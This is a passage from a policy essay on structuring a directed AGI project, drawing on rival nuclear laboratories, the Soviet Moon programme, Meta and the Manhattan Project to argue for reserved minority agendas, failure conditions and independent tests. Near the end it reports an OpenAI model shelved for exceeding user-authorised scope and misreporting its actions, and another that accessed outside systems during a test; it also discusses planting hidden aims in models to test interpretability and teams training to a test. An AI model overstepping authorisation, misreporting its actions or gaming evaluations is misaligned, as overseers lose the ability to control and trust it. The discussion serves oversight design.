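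Rivals can also be wrong about each other. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore reviewed Los Alamos's W88 warhead, wrongly concluded that it was unsafe and advised against building it, according to Washington Monthly. A rival team should therefore be able to demand an answer or an experiment, but not to veto the main line. Even a hostile rival can be useful to outsiders. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studies the weapons laboratories, told the magazine that people at Los Alamos were his best source on what was wrong with Livermore's giant laser. A review board could likewise ask an AGI project's rival team what is wrong with the main line.

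Good checking seems to depend on having rival ideas. Each weapons laboratory develops its own computer codes, and Peercy said their models give different answers. A project with only one model might not know it had a problem, although a disagreement between models doesn't reveal which one is right. The reviewers also need to keep building things. The National Academies warned that the laboratories had held no full design competition since 1992, and that soon nobody would have hands-on experience of design and testing.

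Sandia, a third laboratory, which makes the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, tried to create a rival inside one organisation. Its California branch took pride in designing systems differently from the main site in New Mexico, and in the 1990s the two sites reviewed each other's work. Sandia has since combined the California work with a programme spread across both sites. That may have been efficient, but a separate director could resist such a merger.

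### The Soviet Moon programme

Rival teams can also ruin a project if nobody chooses between them in time. The Soviet Union tried to reach the Moon in the 1960s with several design bureaus, each under a powerful chief designer. Sergei Korolev was responsible for the N-1, a giant rocket for landing cosmonauts. He and Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of Soviet rocket engines, disagreed about its propellants. They almost came to blows and eventually stopped communicating, according to *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014). Korolev turned instead to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who had almost no experience designing rocket engines.

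Glushko allied with a third designer, Vladimir Chelomei, who wanted to send cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon* recounts that Chelomei had gained influence by hiring Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's son. Chelomei's bureau soon had the largest project budget of all.

The Soviet leadership could have settled these disputes, and the Academy of Sciences advised it on which craft should fly. But according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the leadership chose only after rival bureaus had built their hardware, which made a single plan for reaching the Moon difficult. After Khrushchev lost power in 1964, Korolev lobbied to take over the flight around the Moon. A compromise in October 1965 put his spacecraft on Chelomei's rocket and left the landing as a separate programme with the N-1, according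 to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Neither programme took a cosmonaut to the Moon.

The programme suffered from Korolev's death in January 1966 as well as from the rivalry. Glushko may have been right about the N-1, which failed as he had warned. But his independence didn't help the programme correct its mistake, because he could withhold his engines without persuading anyone that his propellants were better.

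Livermore and Los Alamos could each design a complete nuclear explosive, so the armed forces could give one weapon to the winner and the next to the loser. A Moon mission, by contrast, needed engines, a rocket and a spacecraft that worked together, so one designer's refusal could hold up everyone else. In an AGI project, a rival team could study models on its own, but only one design can go into each major run. The charter should therefore ensure that neither director controls something the other can't replace, such as the only tools for running a large experiment. It should also name the person or board that will choose between their plans and set a date for that choice before each run.

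### What happened at Meta

Meta recently had two research groups with different views of how to build advanced AI. Turing Award winner Yann LeCun joined the company in 2013 to set up the lab now called FAIR. Fortune (2025) reports that LeCun expects that large language models, the systems behind most chatbots, will never reason and plan as well as people. He prefers "world models", which would learn cause and effect from video and spatial data, and has said they may take about a decade to mature.

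In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, decided that the company had fallen behind OpenAI and Google and reorganised its AI work, according to Commersant, which cites the Financial Times. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence unit. LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox, now had to report to Wang, according to a repost of a news article, *Meta’s star AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to leave for own startup*. Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on GPT-4 at OpenAI, became the new unit's chief scientist (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Meta also cut 600 jobs and laid off some of FAIR's senior directors. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving.

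These reports describe a commercial decision to put products ahead of long-term research, and former employees told Fortune that FAIR had been "dying a slow death" as a result. The reports don't show that Meta tested world models and rejected them on scientific grounds. They also don't establish that Meta forced LeCun out. He said he wanted to pursue world models in a new company, and SiliconANGLE suggests only that his doubts about language models were "perhaps" part of the reason. Zuckerberg's choice was defensible, since Meta's rivals had pulled ahead with language models, which have kept improving quickly.

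LeCun was famous, ran his own laboratory and had spent 12 years at the company, but he had no guaranteed reporting line to its top leadership. When the strategy changed, he ended up reporting to the head of the unit that was pursuing the other approach. A charter can forbid the rival director from ever reporting to the chief scientist or to anyone who runs the main line of research.

LeCun could at least take his ideas elsewhere. By December 2025 he was in talks to raise money for a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, at a valuation of about $3.5 billion (Smith, 2025). LeCun also said that Meta would be a partner, so the company may benefit if he is right. A scientist who left the only authorised AGI project could not start another, so its leaders would have less reason to fear that a dissenter would quit. A separate director is therefore more valuable in such a project than in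 a company.

### What a second team would cost

Greg Mello, a critic of the weapons laboratories, accepts that peer review is good but argues that too much duplication leads laboratories to invent new missions for themselves (Mello 2014). In an AGI project, the largest duplicated expense could be training. Suppose each of the six major runs costs $1 billion, with $900 million spent on initial training, in which the model learns from a huge amount of general data, and $100 million on later training that shapes its behaviour. The rival team could work in three ways.

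| What the rival team trains | Extra cost over six runs | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its own full-size model every time | $6 billion | Mistakes that both teams make |
| Only the later stage, starting from the main line's model | $600 million | Problems that begin in the initial training |
| Its own models at a tenth of the cost | $600 million | Problems that appear only in larger models |

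Combining the two cheaper options would cost $1.2 billion, a fifth of the price of full duplication, and each would partly cover the other's weakness. The weapons laboratories made a similar compromise, because even during the Cold War it was too expensive to build a prototype for every design competition. But this would be most of the $1.5 billion reserved for minority agendas over five years in the worked example, so the rival team needs its own budget to avoid using up the money meant for the other agendas.

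A second team would also give more people access to dangerous models. Forethought points out that some security risks grow with the number of separate security systems, and others with the total number of people and buildings. If two data centres each had an independent 5% chance of having a model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). Putting both teams in one well-protected data centre would avoid most of that increase, though the extra staff would still add some risk.

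The third drawback is racing. Forethought warns that teams inside a single project could race each other, although competition might also encourage them to examine each other's systems and improve their own safety work. Sybil Francis, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the two nuclear laboratories, argues that their rivalry drove the arms race as much as the Soviet Union did, according to *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011), a New York Times article reposted by Philosophy of Science Portal. Teller's promise to the Navy turned out well, but a director who made a similar promise about AGI might have to skip safety tests to keep it.

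### What the teams should share

The weapons laboratories share expensive equipment but keep their methods separate. Bartman reports that Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia divided time equally on Sierra, a supercomputer at Livermore. Each laboratory ran its own simulation codes, and Livermore's head of weapons physics called the separation "a very explicit decision". An AGI project could do the same by giving both teams one secure computer system and the same training data, while each team writes its own safety tests and analysis tools. The rival team could then study the main line's latest model without taking a copy off the system. An error in the shared data would affect both teams, so the rival team should be free to replace part of that data.

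The teams should tell each other about accidents and dangerous capabilities immediately. During the Cold War, the laboratories shared the results when a test fell short so that they could find the flaw together. For ordinary safety assessments, the teams could each write down a verdict on a model before reading the other's, then exchange full results a week later. This would keep their first judgements independent without hiding evidence for long.

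Badly run competitions can make the teams less willing to cooperate. In a study of a possible replacement warhead, the two weapons laboratories produced innovative designs, but the National Academies found that the process caused "deep resentments". Experts from the two laboratories could not criticise each other's ideas or answer technical criticism before officials saw the final designs. The Academies recommended publishing the requirements and selection criteria before work begins, and letting each side review the other's design and reply to criticism of its own. In the worked example, the two teams could exchange their plans three months before a training run and answer each other's objections within a month, leaving two months for a decision.

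To limit racing, the project should hold both teams to the same safety checkpoints and cap the compute that either can use without approval. Neither team should gain by finishing early. If officials say that the first team with a working design will lead the next run, both directors have a reason to cut tests. If officials instead compare the designs on a date fixed in advance, a team that finishes a month early can spend that month looking for problems.

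## Deciding when an agenda is dropped or promoted

A rival team can have its own director, a secure budget and a finished plan three months before the next training run, and still have no effect on the project's direction. The chief scientist can't take the team's money but can call its results disappointing, and nobody can prove otherwise if the charter doesn't define a disappointing result. Or the chief scientist can praise the team every year without ever agreeing to compare its plan with the main line's. In both cases, the main line keeps getting the training runs.

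### How often the project has to recognise success

In the worked example, a 15% reserve for five independent minority agendas raises the chance of a safe system from 60% to 67.5%, but only if the project always recognises an agenda that works and switches to it. If it does so one time in five, the total is:

0.58 + 0.42 × 0.226 × 0.2 ≈ 0.599

At 59.9%, the project would do slightly better by spending everything on the main line. It would have funded five teams and then usually ignored the one that was right. The recognition rate it needs depends on how much the agendas differ.

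| How the minority agendas are related | Recognition rate at which the reserve breaks even |
|---|---|
| All five are independent | 21% |
| Three stand or fall together, the other two are independent | 33% |
| All five stand or fall together | 95% |

Switching too readily also lowers the chance of success. If a project that recognises successful minority agendas half the time also abandons a sound main line 5% of the time, its chance of success falls by 2.9 percentage points (0.58 × 0.05), from 62.8% to 59.9%.

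### How Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun

The Manhattan Project made a switch of this kind in 1944. Los Alamos, under Robert Oppenheimer, was working on two ways to set off a nuclear explosion. One was a gun that would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another so the two could sustain a chain reaction. The other was implosion, in which surrounding explosives would squeeze a ball of the metal until it could do the same.

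The project put gun designs first because guns were familiar. Lenfle (2011) writes in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, the project's director, still wanted a backup for the plutonium gun, and that a small group worked on implosion. Seth Neddermeyer was implosion's main advocate. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project, Deke Parsons, who ran the ordnance work, gave implosion a low priority, and Neddermeyer did his early tests in relative obscurity. *Technical Review to August 1944*, part of the laboratory's history, calls implosion a "dark horse" that at first had too little support for the difficulties it faced.

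Implosion's prospects improved in autumn 1943, when the mathematician John von Neumann visited and argued for a much faster version, which would compress the metal so that a bomb needed less of it and could tolerate more impurities. On 28 October the laboratory's governing board decided to strengthen the programme. But its priority rose slowly, because the engineers had organised their work around the gun. Still, the laboratory brought in George Kistiakowsky to direct the effort, and that winter it began building a plant to cast large explosive charges.

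Meanwhile, the physicist Emilio Segrè was measuring how often plutonium atoms split on their own. Each split releases neutrons, and too many neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. Hoddeson and Westfall (2010), in *Introduction*, describe three graduate students who drove every day to a log cabin 14 miles from the main laboratory to take these measurements. According to the Nuclear Museum, Segrè received the first sample of plutonium from a reactor on 5 April 1944. Lenfle reports that its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which came from a particle accelerator.

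Further measurements confirmed the problem in July, and the laboratory stopped work on the plutonium gun on the 17th. Three days later, Oppenheimer ordered "all possible priority" for implosion while continuing work on the uranium gun (Carr, 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). On 14 August he formally set up two new divisions to develop implosion.

By early July, the gun's engineers had proved the design so thoroughly that only a pressure of 90,000 pounds per square inch would permanently deform the barrel. The evidence that ruled the gun out came from physicists who weren't building it. Implosion was promoted even though, according to *Technical Review to August 1944*, there was in July 1944 "not a single experimental result that gave good reason to believe" in a plutonium bomb of any kind. Oppenheimer chose it because the only alternative, removing the troublesome isotope from the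 plutonium, would have required another huge plant and taken too much time.

The laboratory could switch to implosion more easily because that programme had already been growing for nine months. The casting plant didn't run steadily until August 1944, and if the laboratory had waited for Segrè's results before starting to build it, the bomb would probably have come months later. So a project that keeps only a small team on its reserve agenda may not be able to switch in time.

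Los Alamos took about three and a half months to go from the first reactor sample to a decision, one more to reorganise, and another 11 to test a bomb, which it did on 16 July 1945. At that speed, a directed AGI project that found evidence against its main agenda in month 12 would choose another in month 15 and have it ready in month 27, too late for the third training run but in time for the fourth.

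### What alignment research has and lacks

Segrè's measurement settled the question because everyone agreed on what it meant. Physicists knew how fast a gun could fire and could work out how many stray neutrons the design could tolerate. Nobody can yet calculate from a measurement of one AI system that a training method will fail on a more capable one. Even in ordinary science, as Wu and O'Connor note, researchers may reasonably disagree about whether two sets of data are comparable.

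Alignment researchers can still decisively refute narrower claims. For example, one team could secretly train an unwanted aim into each of ten models and ask an interpretability team to find them. If the interpretability team finds only two, its method doesn't work reliably on that kind of model. Finding all ten, however, wouldn't show that the method could detect an aim that arose by accident in a stronger model. Segrè's result was similarly one-sided, since it ruled out the plutonium gun design without showing that implosion would work.

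A charter can keep an alternative alive through a reserved share or a rival team, but it can't guarantee that the leader will be willing to switch to it. Oppenheimer was in charge of both methods and still had the uranium gun to fall back on. A chief scientist who had invented the main approach would find it much harder to drop. Parsons, who had favoured the gun, kept a senior job and took charge of the bomb's overall construction and delivery. A charter could similarly promise the staff of a dropped agenda posts elsewhere in the project, which would give them less reason to keep defending it.

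Los Alamos could also test implosion in a desert before anyone relied on it. If an AGI project's main agenda fails and no other agenda has good evidence behind it, promoting the least bad one may be a mistake. Hastings-Woodhouse wants project leaders to keep the option of giving up on building AGI quickly if compelling evidence shows that they can't do it safely. Postponing the next run should be an option whenever the project compares its agendas.

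### Failure conditions written in advance

At the start of every interval between runs, each agenda's team, including the main line's, should state what result would count against its agenda. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Agenda | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training a model to behave well (main line) | The model breaks rules at least twice as often when testers disguise a test as real use |
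| Interpretability | The team finds fewer than six of ten aims that other researchers have hidden in models |
| Mathematical guarantees | The team can't prove a useful limit on the behaviour of even a small model |

The easiest way to cheat is to choose a test that almost any agenda would pass. Suppose a board thinks an agenda is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If a sound agenda would pass the test 95% of the time and an unsound one 90% of the time, a pass raises the board's confidence that the agenda is sound only from 50% to 51%. If an unsound agenda would pass 30% of the time, a pass raises the board's confidence to 76%. The board can't know these figures, but it can ask the agenda's supporters and critics to write down beforehand how likely they think a pass is. If the critics also expect a pass, the project needs a different test.

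A failure condition needs a number, a date and a consequence, because a vague one can be evaded. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025, for example, that the AI company xAI had named the benchmarks it would use to track dangerous capabilities, but not the scores that would make it respond.

A chief scientist could also set a minority agenda a target it has no chance of reaching. A team with $60 million a year shouldn't have to match results that cost the main line $1.7 billion. The review board should approve every condition. Honest researchers will sometimes learn that they chose a poor measure, so the board should allow later changes, but only for tests that the project hasn't yet run.

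### Tests written by other people

The people who write a test should not belong to the team that has to pass it. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but outsiders can have conflicts too. If they all come from the main line, they may design tests that only the main line's methods can pass. If their next contract depends on the chief scientist, they may be lenient toward the agenda the chief scientist favours. Each set of tests should have authors from at least two alignment paradigms, and the review board should appoint them.

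A team could also train its model on the test, even without seeing the questions. A general description may be enough for the team to fix the particular behaviour the testers will look for and leave the underlying fault alone. The testers should keep some tests secret until training has finished, and change them after every run. The team should be able to object to the method beforehand and to any faulty question afterwards.

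Some failures will result from flaws in the test. An interpretability team might miss a hidden aim because the testers planted it so clumsily that the model never acted on it. If failing a test would close an agenda, the project should repeat the test with one designed by different testers.

### Fixed dates and a casting vote

In the worked example, the safety assessments end in months 7, 17, 27, 37 and 47, each three months before the next run begins. These are sensible dates for comparing the agendas, because the project has fresh results and can still change its plan. Fixing the dates also prevents anyone from timing a verdict to suit themselves.

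Teams could still manipulate the timing by reporting good results early and saying that bad ones need more work. A missing result should therefore count as a failure, unless the log of compute requests shows that the project never gave the team the compute it needed to finish.

One failure shouldn't close a minority agenda. A reasonable rule would be to warn the team after the first failure and close the agenda after a second in a row, which gives each team at least ten months to recover. The money should then go to another minority agenda. If it went to the main line, the chief scientist would gain from every closure.

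Promotion can also happen in steps. A minority agenda that passes its tests while the main line fails could first get three times its usual compute, then a trial on a model costing a tenth as much as a major run, and then the leading role in a major run. Los Alamos did something similar when it expanded the implosion programme in 1943 and reorganised around it in 1944. A chief scientist could stall by asking for one more trial at every step, so the charter should set a deadline for each step.

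The AGI project may not have to choose a single winning agenda. The Manhattan Project at first treated its methods of enriching uranium as competitors. But in June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using thermal diffusion, which the project's leaders had discarded at the start, to enrich the uranium slightly before other plants enriched it further. Lenfle reports that three methods were working in sequence by the following spring. An AGI project should keep the data, code and models of every closed agenda in case someone finds a use for them.

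If the chief scientist and the review board still disagree, the body that appoints the chief scientist should decide. Its members will probably know less about alignment than either side, so they may defer to the more famous scientist. The chief scientist could also present the choice as whether to delay the schedule, when the question is which plan has better evidence. Each side should submit a short written case that answers the same questions, and the appointing body should give reasons for its choice by a fixed date, such as month 19 for the third run. Since even experts often can't agree on close questions in alignment, the appointing body should prefer decisions that the project can reverse.

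### Why OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope of what users had authorised and the other on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

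A standard stopped a commercially valuable release, even though OpenAI both wanted to sell the model and ran the tests. This is encouraging because it shows that safety tests can override a schedule. But the decision was much easier than dropping a paradigm, because OpenAI could compare the new model with an earlier one and keep selling the earlier one. Its staff could also agree to hold back the new model without agreeing on why it had got worse.

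The choice between agendas depends on why a model was shelved. A researcher who believes in the company's training methods could see two faults to fix in the next model. A sceptic could say a method is failing if a more capable model is also less honest about what it has done. Shelving one model doesn't settle which of them is right.

The same is true of an earlier pause. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. The pause was a serious step, but improving the security around a model doesn't show that the company has reassessed how it trains it.

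A charter could connect the two kinds of decision by counting failures. For example, if two models in a row do worse than their predecessors on the same test, the main line would meet its failure condition and the board would have to compare it with the alternatives. A project could avoid this by training each new model to pass that one test, so the secret tests would need to cover the same behaviour.

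### The cost of delay

The main objection is that a project with too many checks could spend years on bad ideas and agree on the right one too late. In the network models, variety does usually slow agreement, and it can make disagreement permanent. Outsiders can also exploit a long dispute. Wu and O'Connor give the example of tobacco interests, which funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. In an AGI project, a ministry that wanted faster progress could similarly back whichever agenda produced the most reassuring results.

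The Manhattan Project is a good reply to part of the objection. Its leaders pursued several methods at once because they were short of time. In 1942 James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, warned that by discarding methods early they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Groves said that time mattered more than money. Testing one approach after another is cheaper, but if the first fails, the project has to start again.

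Work on a bad idea can also be useful. Los Alamos spent months on a uranium hydride bomb, then reduced it to a low priority in spring 1944 after measurements showed that the bomb would be inefficient. But some of the programme's measurements had led physicists to expect the plutonium isotope that later ruled out the gun, according to *Technical Review to August 1944*. They might have discovered the problem anyway when the reactor sample arrived, but the failed programme gave them a reason to look for it.

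This reply has limits. The Manhattan Project had an enormous budget and is famous because it succeeded, and nobody knows how it would have gone with fewer methods. Lenfle also notes that economists at RAND, a US research organisation, found in the 1950s that the benefit of adding approaches falls quickly after three or four. That may not apply to long shots. In the worked example, if the minority agendas are independent, the first adds 2.1 percentage points to the chance of success and the fifth still adds 1.7. But a project whose agendas overlap could close two of the five and lose very little.

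The objection is strongest if a rival state is close behind. Most of the procedure fits into the three months that the project already spends preparing each run, so it adds little delay unless it reveals a reason to change course. If the rival could win only because of such a delay, and its win counts as complete failure, the reserve and its checks would still be worthwhile as long as the delay gave the rival less than about an 11% chance of winning (1 − 0.600/0.675). That limit falls to about 4% if the project recognises successful agendas only half the time. With a rival a few months behind, the delay could easily raise the rival's chance above that limit.

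In that case a drafter could reasonably drop the full comparison of agendas before every run and require one only when the main line meets its failure condition. Dropping the failure conditions and outside tests would save much less time and remove the project's best warning that it was about to win with a system it couldn't control. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, such a system would be dangerous whichever country built it. An agreement between rivals would reduce the pressure on both. OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop, but a charter can't assume governments will adopt any.

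A chief scientist who wants to skip a comparison has a motive to exaggerate how close the rival is. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Nazi Germany, but work continued at full speed after Germany surrendered, ten weeks before the first bomb test. The estimate of a rival's progress should come from people outside the chief scientist's chain of command, such as the separate geopolitics division that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. If the appointing body waives a comparison because of that estimate, the waiver should cover only one run.
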